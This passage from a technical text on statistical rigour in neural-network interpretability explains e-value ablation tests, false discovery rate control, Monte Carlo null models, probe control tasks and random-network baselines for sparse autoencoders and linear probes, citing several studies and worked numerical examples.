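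Even if the SAE was trained on the held-out texts, testing a latent against a label is fairly safe, because SAE training normally uses no labels and so can't fit chance patterns in them. Claims about the texts themselves, for example that they fall into distinct groups, are riskier because the dictionary may have adapted to peculiarities of those texts. Movva and colleagues avoided this risk by training their SAEs without the held-out texts.

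Fresh texts from the same source have the same quirks. The supposed reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues examined would pass again on held-out texts from the same collection, because they contain the same stock openings. Only testing on a different kind of text could expose the mistake.

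## Testing latents by ablation with e-values

Held-out texts can confirm that a latent tracks a label, but they don't show whether the network uses the latent. To find that out, the researcher has to test the causal null hypothesis that removing the latent leaves the output unchanged on average. Each latent needs its own ablated run on every prompt, so checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough would save a lot of computation.

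E-values allow a researcher to check the result after every prompt, which ordinary p-values don't. A researcher who checks a standard test at ten equally spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will flag a latent with no effect about 19% of the time.

### Betting against the null

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the payout of a bet that costs 1. Under the null hypothesis, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence against the null. An e-process is the capital of a gambler who keeps betting. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, provided the decision to stop uses only results already seen.

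Suppose the output of interest is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Let $D_t$ be the drop in this probability on prompt $t$ when the researcher ablates the latent, so $D_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The researcher starts with a capital of 1. Before each prompt, the researcher chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 on the basis of earlier results. After $n$ prompts the capital is

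$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^n (1 + \lambda_t D_t).$$

All the randomness comes from drawing the prompts. If they are independent and ablation has no average effect, each factor has an expected value of 1 given the earlier prompts, and $K_n$ is an e-process. The following example uses five prompts and a constant stake of 0.5.

| Prompt | Probability with the latent | Probability without it | Drop | Factor | Capital |
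|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.57 |

A capital of 1.57 is weak evidence. Ville's inequality gives the level at which the researcher may reject the null hypothesis:

$$P(K_n \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \leq \alpha.$$

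To see why, take $\alpha = 0.05$ and imagine a gambler who stops when their capital reaches 20 or the prompts run out. Under the null hypothesis, the average capital when the gambler stops is at most 1. If the gambler reached 20 with probability $p$, the average would be at least $20p$, so $p$ can't exceed 0.05. This bound covers every time the researcher might have looked.

The ablation has to isolate the latent, so Guo and colleagues leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If only the ablated run used the SAE's reconstruction, the difference between the two runs would include that error. They ablate the latent at every token after the first. Ablating only at the last token would miss many effects. In three of their four models, a last-token probe missed the predicted ablation effect of about a third of the selected latents, nearly always because the latent fired only on earlier tokens.

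The stake affects the test's power but not its validity. Suppose ablation lowers the probability by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. At a stake of 0.5, the capital tends to shrink even though the null hypothesis is false, because a gain does not make up for a loss of the same percentage. At the best constant stake, about 0.22, the capital grows by roughly 0.2% per prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adjusts the stake after every observation. In its experiments, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with intervals that ignore the variance.

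The bet above wins only if ablation lowers the probability. Some ablations raise it, as in the example where removing a latent made "Turkish" more likely. To detect changes in either direction, a researcher can run a second betting process for a rise and average the two processes. To test whether the average drop exceeds a minimum effect $d_{\min}$, the researcher can replace $D_t$ with $D_t - d_{\min}$.

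### From e-values to a list of flags

The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced, turns $m$ e-values into a list of flags. Sort them from largest to smallest, $e_{[1]} \geq \dots \geq e_{[m]}$, and find

$$R = \max\Big\{k : e_{[k]} \geq \frac{m}{\alpha k}\Big\}.$$

Then flag the $R$ latents with the largest e-values. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) applied to the numbers $1/e_j$, but it controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under any dependence between the latents. The proof takes two lines. Every flagged latent has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \leq \alpha E_j/m$, and therefore

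$$\text{FDP} = \sum_{j \text{ null}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ flagged}\}}{R} \leq \sum_{j \text{ null}} \frac{\alpha E_j}{m}.$$

Each null $E_j$ has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha m_0/m$, where $m_0$ is the number of true nulls. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

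The same proof fails for p-values because $1/p$ has an infinite expected value when $p$ is uniform. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, makes the expected value finite by setting $1/p$ to zero for p-values above $\alpha$ and otherwise rounding it down just enough to leave BH's flags unchanged. The expected value is then exactly $H_m$, the factor in the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction.

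Small errors in the e-values do limited harm. Wang and Ramdas point out that if null e-values have expected values of up to 1.2, the FDR is at most 1.2 times the chosen level. However, an e-process multiplies together one factor per prompt, so errors in the factors compound. If dependence between successive prompts gives each factor an expected value of 1.002, the capital's expected value is about 1.2 after 100 prompts but 7.4 after 1,000.

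The table lists what e-BH requires with 89 candidates at a level of 0.05. The last column assumes that each prompt multiplies the capital by 1.1, which happens when ablation lowers the probability by 0.2 on every prompt and the stake is 0.5.

| Latents flagged | E-value that each needs | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 79 |
| 2 | 890 | 72 |
| 6 | 297 | 60 |
| 10 | 178 | 55 |
| 89 | 20 | 32 |

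The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, flagging a single latent requires an e-value of 655,360, which takes only 141 prompts at this rate. Each prompt requires 32,768 ablated runs, so the number of latents accounts for most of the compute.

E-values are an inefficient way to analyse a fixed number of prompts. For normally distributed averages, a z-score of $z$ corresponds to an e-value of at most $e^{z^2/2}$, even if the researcher chose the ideal stake. Flagging six of 89 candidates therefore requires z-scores of at least 3.37. One-sided p-values would require 2.71 with BH and 3.21 with BY, which, like the e-value method, is valid under any dependence. So if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance and has valid p-values, BY can flag slightly weaker effects here. The main reason to use e-values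 for ablation is that the researcher can stop early.

Two methods can recover some of the lost power. Wang and Ramdas describe how to scale up e-values whose null distribution is known, often by a factor between 1.3 and 10 in their idealised examples. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) gives a version of e-BH that flags everything the original does and sometimes more.

### Stopping when the latents share prompts

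A researcher testing many latents looks at all the results before deciding to stop. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that e-processes that are valid separately may not be valid together. Each one must remain an e-process even when the researcher also knows the results for all the other latents.

Suppose a researcher tests latent A by ablating it on 200 prompts, then tests its near copy B on the same prompts in the same order. The researcher can roughly predict from A's results how B's capital will rise and fall. If they use this prediction to stop B's test when its capital is near its peak, the expected value of the stopped capital exceeds 1 even when neither latent has an average effect.

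Testing every latent on each prompt before drawing the next avoids this, because earlier results carry no information about a new prompt drawn independently. Drawing fresh prompts for each latent also works. Either way, the researcher can stop testing latents whose capital has shrunk and use the remaining runs on promising ones. The review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that e-BH still controls the FDR when earlier results determine which hypotheses to test next.

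### Six latents in GPT-2 Small

In a poster at an ICML 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing, Khera combined e-processes from paired ablations with e-BH. On a synthetic task with known important latents, the false discovery proportion (FDP) was zero for all ten random seeds at a level of 0.05, and latents with larger effects were easier to recover. Ten lists without a false flag are modest evidence by themselves, because that result would still be plausible if as many as a quarter of all such lists contained one. The proof of e-BH gives a stronger reason to trust the error rate, as long as the e-processes are valid.

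Khera then applied the method to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. In this task, a prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to". The model should continue with the name that has appeared only once, here "Anna". e-BH flagged six of 89 candidate latents from public SAEs at a level of 0.05. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task.

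How much those interpretations add depends on how many of the other 83 candidates have descriptions that fit equally well. If 80% of all the candidates did, six latents drawn at random would include at least five with such descriptions about two-thirds of the time. If only 20% did, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time.

The choice of candidates also affects the threshold. The residual-stream SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*). If a researcher picks 89 of them using the same prompts that later supply the ablation results, the selection can favour latents that had large effects on those prompts by chance. Wang and Ramdas show that e-BH remains valid after any selection if $m$ counts all the latents the researcher selected from. To flag six latents, each would then need an e-value of at least 81,920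 instead of 297. If the researcher chooses the candidates on separate prompts, $m$ is 89.

Khera also applied knockoffs with a Gaussian model to the same data, and they flagged nothing. This is weak evidence about which method has more power, because knockoff+ at a level of 0.05 must flag either at least 20 latents or none. It would flag none even if it ranked the six latents perfectly and all the others were null. To flag six, it would need a level of at least 0.167.

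The methods also test different null hypotheses (conditional for knockoffs, causal for Khera's procedure), and knockoffs don't use the ablated runs. A fairer comparison would run both methods on a task with at least 20 latents that violate both null hypotheses and count how many of them each method finds.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi screened latents on this task for association with the model's success or failure. GPT-2 Small answered 79.7% of their 300 prompts correctly, and the firing of 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes after Holm's correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni's. Their list differs in length from Khera's partly because the two studies used different candidates and different tests.

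### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers sometimes say that an SAE has recovered a feature because a latent's decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with the feature's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this criterion in a toy network whose true features are known. The network is trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs, and the training loss weights some features more heavily than others. After training, the network represented 22 features and dropped the other 10.

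Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign. The causal test used inputs that contained only the feature being tested. Bal set the matched latent to zero and compared the drop in that feature's reconstruction with the average change in the other features.

In the best SAE, which allowed four active latents per input, 2 of the 22 matched latents had no effect when ablated, compared with 17 of 22 (77%) in a deliberately poor SAE that allowed 13. The latents with no effect never fired on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature, so there was nothing to remove.

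Bal's abstract applies the 77% to matches with a cosine of at least 0.90, the usual standard for recovery. But only one of the 17 latents met that standard, with a cosine of 0.92, so the figure mostly reflects poor matches. A later run with deterministic code gives a better estimate. In that run, 18 of the poor SAE's 22 matches reached 0.90, and 3 of those 18 never fired. The best SAE again had 2 failures out of 22. The poor SAE had changed a great deal, though. In the original experiments, only about 11% of features met the standard on average.

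The two failures in the best SAE had cosines above 0.999. The toy network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions on one axis, and the SAE learned one latent for the whole axis. Its encoder never outputs negative values, so the latent fires for one feature and stays at zero for the other. Because Bal ignored the sign, the latent counted as a near-perfect match for both. A signed cosine would have revealed the mistake without any ablation.

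These latents could still steer the network. When Bal forced one of them to a negative value, the feature it never fires for rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average. So ablation can't rule out that a direction is useful for steering, though Bal used a value that the encoder never produces.

Bal also tested a production SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 hand-written concepts, and estimated each concept's direction from eight examples and eight counterexamples. Only seven matches reached a cosine similarity of 0.5, and in one of those the latent never fired. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is 0.4% to 58%.

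An e-process handles such latents correctly but wastes compute on them, because every drop is zero and the capital stays at 1. Counting how often each candidate fires on relevant texts takes much less compute, because one ordinary run per text covers the whole dictionary.

### Copies, unnatural states and shared damage

Ablating one latent at a time can miss a mechanism that has a backup. In the French example, ablating latent A alone changes the model's predictions on only 1% of French texts, because its near copy B compensates on the rest. Suppose the probability of a French word drops by 0.5 when neither is active. At a stake of 0.5, the capital then takes about 3,400 French texts on average to reach 1,780 if the researcher ablates only A, but 34 texts are enough if the researcher ablates both.

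The researcher has to ablate A and B jointly, because their separate e-values contain little evidence and combining them wouldn't help much. With 89 candidates there are 3,916 pairs, so flagging just one pair requires an e-value of 78,320, which A and B together reach after 51 texts. The number of texts barely rises, but each text now takes 3,916 ablated runs instead of 89. Testing all groups of three or more quickly becomes infeasible.

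An ablation may also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. The blog post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. Setting an attention head's output to zero reduced a latent's activation by 57%, while setting the output to its average raised the activation by 7%. The latent may therefore depend on the head's usual output rather than on anything the head adds for a particular text. The post covers one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

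For a latent that rarely fires, zero is the normal value and almost equal to the average, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters mainly for dense latents. Even for a rare latent, ablation leaves the rest of the activation vector reflecting a text that contains the concept, and ordinary text may never produce that combination. An e-process can show that the ablation changes the output, but not whether a natural change in the latent would do the same.

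Under the causal null, any damage also counts as an effect. Removing a latent that supports grammar in general will lower the probability of the correct name in Khera's task, along with the probability of nearly everything else. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, therefore also requires a causal latent's effect to be large enough, specific to the concept and greater than the effects of control latents that fire about as often. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also matches each latent to three controls on average activation.

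Controls fit easily into an e-process. On each prompt, the researcher ablates the latent in one run and a randomly drawn matched control in another. Let $p_t^{\text{latent}}$ and $p_t^{\text{control}}$ be the probabilities of the correct answer in these two runs. The capital is then

$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^n \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(p_t^{\text{control}} - p_t^{\text{latent}})\big).$$

The null hypothesis is now that ablating the latent does no more damage on average than ablating a control. If ablating the latent lowers the probability by 0.20 and ablating a control lowers it by 0.15, the capital grows by 2.5% per prompt at a stake of 0.5. Reaching 1,780 takes 304 prompts instead of 79, because three quarters of the apparent effect is damage that ablating comparable latents also causes.

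Controls from the same dictionary can't show whether the dictionary is any good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were constrained to random values. On a test of causal editing, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

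## Testing directions and probes against scrambled labels and random networks

A researcher who screens a dictionary of 32,768 latents knows to correct for 32,768 tests. Training a linear probe involves searching every direction in activation space, and there are infinitely many, so the researcher has no equivalent count to correct for.

### How much a probe can find by chance

The activation vectors of BERT-base, a 2018 language model that researchers often probe, have 768 entries, so a linear probe on them has 768 weights and a bias, or 769 adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher fits the probe to 769 texts and requires an output of 1 for every positive text and $-1$ for every negative one. This gives 769 linear equations in 769 unknowns, which have a solution if the activation vectors are in general position (here, if no hyperplane contains all of them). The probe can therefore perfectly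 separate up to 769 texts under any labelling, including one from coin flips. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with 1,538 texts in general position, it can still do so for exactly half of all labellings.

Testing the probe on fresh texts removes this problem, because a probe fitted to coin flips will be right on about half of those texts. Statistics computed on the original texts stay inflated. If a label is unrelated to the activations and the sample is large, the direction along which the two groups differ most has a z-score of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. The highest z-score among 32,768 independent latents would average only about 4.1.

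Hotelling's test gives a valid p-value for this search if the activations are roughly normal. But no formula covers a search in which the researcher also tries twelve layers, three ways of averaging over tokens and several penalties, then reports the best probe.

### Monte Carlo p-values

A simulation can cover all of these choices. The researcher scrambles the network, the labels or the direction so that the mechanism in question can't be there, and runs the whole analysis again on this null model. If the original analysis reported the best of twelve layers, each null run must also report its best layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of test for probes, circuits and other explanations alike. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of the real analysis, such as held-out accuracy, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the scores of $B$ null runs. The Monte Carlo p-value is

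$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the real analysis is one more draw from the null model, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ only if $T_{\text{obs}}$ ranks among the highest $\alpha(B+1)$ scores, which has a probability of at most $\alpha$. Ties can only raise the p-value. The test is therefore valid for any $B$, although using fewer null runs reduces its power. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 for 20 runs and 0.0099 for 100.

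That is enough for one probe but not for a screen. To flag $k$ of $m$ latents at a level of 0.05, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs p-values of at most $0.05k/m$, and therefore

$$B + 1 \geq \frac{20m}{k}.$$

Flagging a single latent out of 32,768 takes about 655,000 null runs, and flagging 26 takes about 25,000.

This many runs are practical with shuffled labels. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a tool that looks for predictive features in DNA and RNA sequences, computes rank sums for 100,000 shuffles with one matrix multiplication. It ranks each feature's values once and stores the ranks as the columns of a matrix $Q$. The columns of a second matrix $Y$ contain the shuffled labels, so $Q^\top Y$ gives every feature's rank sum under every shuffle. For 32,768 latents, 4,096 texts and 655,000 shuffles, this would take about 90 trillion multiplications, which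 a modern graphics processor can do in under a minute.

Each null run with a random network needs a new network, a new set of activations and a new SAE. Even unlimited computing power would not give each latent a p-value, because the latents in an SAE trained on a random network do not correspond to particular latents in the original SAE.

Summaries of a whole dictionary, such as the highest score of any latent, are still comparable. If a latent in the real dictionary scores higher than the best latent in each of 19 null runs, its p-value is 0.05 even after correction for the search. With shuffled labels, this method bounds the family-wise error rate (FWER), and Saveliev and colleagues use a version of it.

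Another summary is the number of latents that pass a cut-off. Dividing the average number that pass in the null runs by the number that pass in the real analysis gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion. In the earlier sentiment screen, an average of 1,638 latents would pass the 0.05 cut-off with shuffled labels and 1,788 passed with the real ones, so the estimate is 92%, close to the true 91%. This estimate comes without a guarantee, but a few dozen null runs are enough to calculate it.

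### What each null model tests

| Null model | What it preserves | What a low p-value is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations and the share of each label | The activations are related to the label |
| Control task: each word gets a fixed random label | The network, its activations and the possibility of memorising words | The probe does better than it could by memorising arbitrary labels for words |
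| Random directions | The network and the length of the direction | The direction has more effect than other pushes of that size |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | Single neurons are special, compared with arbitrary directions |
| Reinitialised weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training produced the structure |

The wrong null model can make a test useless. If a researcher randomly rotates all activation vectors and refits a linear probe with a ridge penalty, the probe rotates with them and makes the same predictions. Every null run then scores the same as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. But rotation is a good null model for Knauer and Rodner's search for grandmother cells, because their claim was about single neurons.

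Shuffling also has to preserve the dependence between samples. If all the tokens in a sentence share a label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between sentences, because shuffling them between tokens would treat the tokens as independent.

### Where shuffled labels fail

Shuffled labels work well when each latent has its own test. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) explains that shuffling labels remains valid for comparing two groups even if some of the variables really differ between them. Those variables vary more under shuffling, which only makes the calibration stricter.

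They don't work for scores that depend on all the latents at once, such as regression coefficients, unless no latent at all is related to the label. *FDP control in multivariate linear models using the bootstrap* (2022) gives a short proof. Let $Y = X\beta + \epsilon$, where $X$ contains the latents' activations, and let $P$ be a random shuffle. Then

$$PY = PX\beta + P\epsilon.$$

The shuffled noise $P\epsilon$ behaves just like $\epsilon$, but shuffling turns the signal $X\beta$ into additional noise. The shuffled data therefore don't resemble data in which one particular latent is irrelevant and the others still matter.

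This can make a test too strict or far too lenient. Take latents A and C from the French example, rescale both to variance 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.6. Let the outcome $Y$ equal A plus independent noise with variance 1, so that C satisfies the conditional null. In an ordinary regression, shuffling doubles the noise variance and makes the test too strict. Now suppose the researcher uses a ridge penalty and minimises

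$$E\big[(Y - aA - cC)^2\big] + 0.5\,(a^2 + c^2).$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.60$ and $c \approx 0.16$. The penalty shrinks A's coefficient below 1, which leaves part of the signal unexplained, and C accounts for some of it. Shuffling $Y$ removes the signal, so C's coefficient then varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 for 4,096 texts. The real coefficient is 11 standard deviations from zero, so C gets the smallest possible p-value even though it adds no information beyond A. Saveliev and colleagues avoid the problem by using shuffled labels only to test each feature's association with the label separately.

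Shuffling a latent's own values instead of the labels doesn't help, for the same reason that a shuffled copy is not a valid knockoff. *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) gives an example with correlated features in which this shuffling raised the false discovery rate to nearly 80%, against a target of 10%.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well on fresh texts by memorising words. If "dog" was always a noun in the training sentences, a probe that recognises "dog" will label it correctly in new ones, whether or not the network represents parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can score by memorising. Its control task assigns every word a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy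 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use context. The table includes an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, which represent each word without its context. The control accuracies for this network and for layer 2 were calculated from the published accuracy and selectivity.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
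|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 percentage points in accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on the untrained network came within a percentage point of those on both ELMo layers on the real task. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on layer 2 rely less on word identity than probes on the untrained network, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

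Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks that only the probe itself could learn, but control accuracy also depends on the activations. In their study, control accuracy was higher for the untrained network than for either ELMo layer, while *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task as well as possible by returning each word's label from training. So the control task mostly measures how easily a probe can identify words.

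Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. Selectivity is a useful description, but it has no error rate. A researcher could get a p-value by drawing many random assignments of labels to words, but the test would be easy to pass because real parts of speech follow patterns, such as word endings, that random labels lack.

### Random directions and concept activation vectors

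In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers and tested these directions against chance. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random images. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's vector, then counted how often a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class such as "zebra".

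Any two sets of images give some direction, so they repeated the training with many sets of random images and used a t-test to check that the results were consistent. This was unusually careful for its time, but enough repetitions can make almost any deviation significant, because they all share the same concept images and the researcher decides how many to run. A Monte Carlo p-value doesn't shrink in this way, because it depends on how the real result ranks among the random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later work in which concept vectors gave inconsistent explanations and depended heavily on the choice of images.

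Random directions are now a common control for steering, because any large enough perturbation might change the model's behaviour. *CogBias* (2026) used probe directions to reduce cognitive biases in language models and compared them with 100 random directions of the same length. The difference was not significant in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. In the combination with the largest difference, the probe direction changed the bias score by $-0.116$ and random directions changed it by an average of $-0.087$, so three quarters of the apparent effect came from perturbing the model, regardless of direction. The paper tested each direction on only 50 samples per type of bias, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the probe directions.

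A single random direction isn't enough for this comparison, because another might have a different effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one when it steered stories towards or away from social events. That direction lowered the frequency of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the first strength, the probe's direction still did much better, raising the frequency by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, or lowering it by 17.8 when reversed.

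*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steered with the average difference between activations on contrasting examples, and measured a mean effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour. It compared this with 20 directions from each of three null models: directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the real direction did. All three had mean effects near zero. The study also counted how often the real direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the null effects. It was right to treat this count as a description and not as a test, because a Monte Carlo p-value of 0.025 requires at least 39 null draws.

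The distribution of the random directions matters as well as their number. Activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space will largely miss these. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore also draws directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. Its third null model starts from pairs of contrasting examples. If $d_i$ is the difference between the activations in pair $i$, the steering direction is the average of the $d_i$, and the null direction is

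$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability.

*SteerCheck* points out that such a direction can still be related to the real one. Suppose every $d_i$ is the sum of a shared part $\mu$ and an unrelated part of the same length that differs from pair to pair. Random signs shrink both parts by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio doesn't change. Once the researcher rescales $v$ to the original length, its cosine similarity with $\mu$ has a root-mean-square value of about 0.59, however many pairs there are. Half of these null directions will steer the model the intended way, which makes the test conservative.

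### The dead salmon and 100 random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests, and found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Adding the correction removes the result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produced the same kind of error with a BERT model that had random weights. It correlated the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with the main components of each layer's activations, and some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. These correlations would probably also lose significance after a correction for multiple tests. But a probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and no such correction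 would remove that result.

A probe can work on a random network because the network passes on information about its input. Even if the word embeddings are random, each word always gets the same vector. The average activation over a sentence therefore reflects which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" predicts negative sentiment.

The paper then compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 reinitialised ones, using tenfold cross-validation.

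| Task | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance | The last layers are significantly better |

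In the third experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and had random weights only in later layers. These random layers reduced the explained variance from about 45% to 38%. The trained network's last layers scored higher than the random layers by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. So the trained layers contribute to the representation of space, but most of what the probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

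The comparison measures how much the trained network adds, so the paper warns against concluding that the other BERT layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The sentiment result needs similar caution, because a non-significant difference isn't evidence that training adds nothing, and the trained network's advantage over random networks grew in later layers.

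One hundred random networks are also too few to correct for testing every layer. BERT-base has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level would require p-values of at most 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 random networks. Comparing only the best layer of each network would require fewer random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by its automatic interpretability score. A language model writes a description of a latent from the texts that activate it, and the score measures how well a language model can use this description to tell where the latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score is evidence of learned computation. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters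 and on three random versions of each:

- the model as it was before training;
- a version with new random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a version that kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else.

As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

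In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in small models. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which random networks scored clearly lower than trained ones, one with a one-layer transformer and another with models trained on chess games.

They suggest that text itself may already have the sparse structure that SAEs look for. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly inactive features and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

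$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise},$$

which has the same sparse features with new directions. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity even seemed to make their inputs sparser. An SAE on a random network may therefore be correctly describing the text.

Token entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, let $q_v$ be the share of its activation that falls on token $v$ in its top examples. The entropy $-\sum_v q_v \log q_v$ is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. It rose in the later layers of trained models, but latents from random models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. So Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores can't show whether SAEs on trained models find more than SAEs on random ones.

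Stricter criteria can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of three models and repeated the search on random versions. Of 175 features, none reached the paper's threshold in the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in the random version of Mistral 7B. With only one random network per model, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value for each model is 0.5, so the evidence depends on the size of the gap between the trained and random results.

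*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the SAE and left the network intact. Its random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a single latent predicts a concept. The scores for causal editing were nearly equal.

However, the baseline that came closest was only partly random. Training could move each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Training does help, but less than the scores of trained SAEs alone would suggest.

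### Is a random network the right comparison?

Some people object that random networks are too strict a standard, and they are right when the claim is only that information is present in a network's activations. If parts of speech are easy to read from the activations, they are present even if a random network passes them on too, so shuffled labels are the better null model for that claim. But in papers that probe for "world models" or "reasoning", the claim is usually that the network learned to compute something, and then researchers have to subtract whatever a random network passes on.

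Others object that random networks are too weak a standard, and this seems to me the more serious problem for safety claims.

A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so almost anything that training improves will pass a test against random networks. A deception probe could perform better on the trained network than on 100 random ones because the trained network represents formality or topic better, and deceptive texts happen to differ from honest ones in both. The p-value would be valid, but the probe's label would still be wrong, because the test estimates how much training improves the probe's performance, not whether the probe detects deception. In the simplicial-complex study, comparing trained with random networks exposed a mistake, but passing that comparison would not have confirmed any particular interpretation.

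Researchers can also randomize a network in more than one way. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than the model before training did. A researcher who tries several null models and reports the one that gives the lowest p-value has made another uncounted choice.

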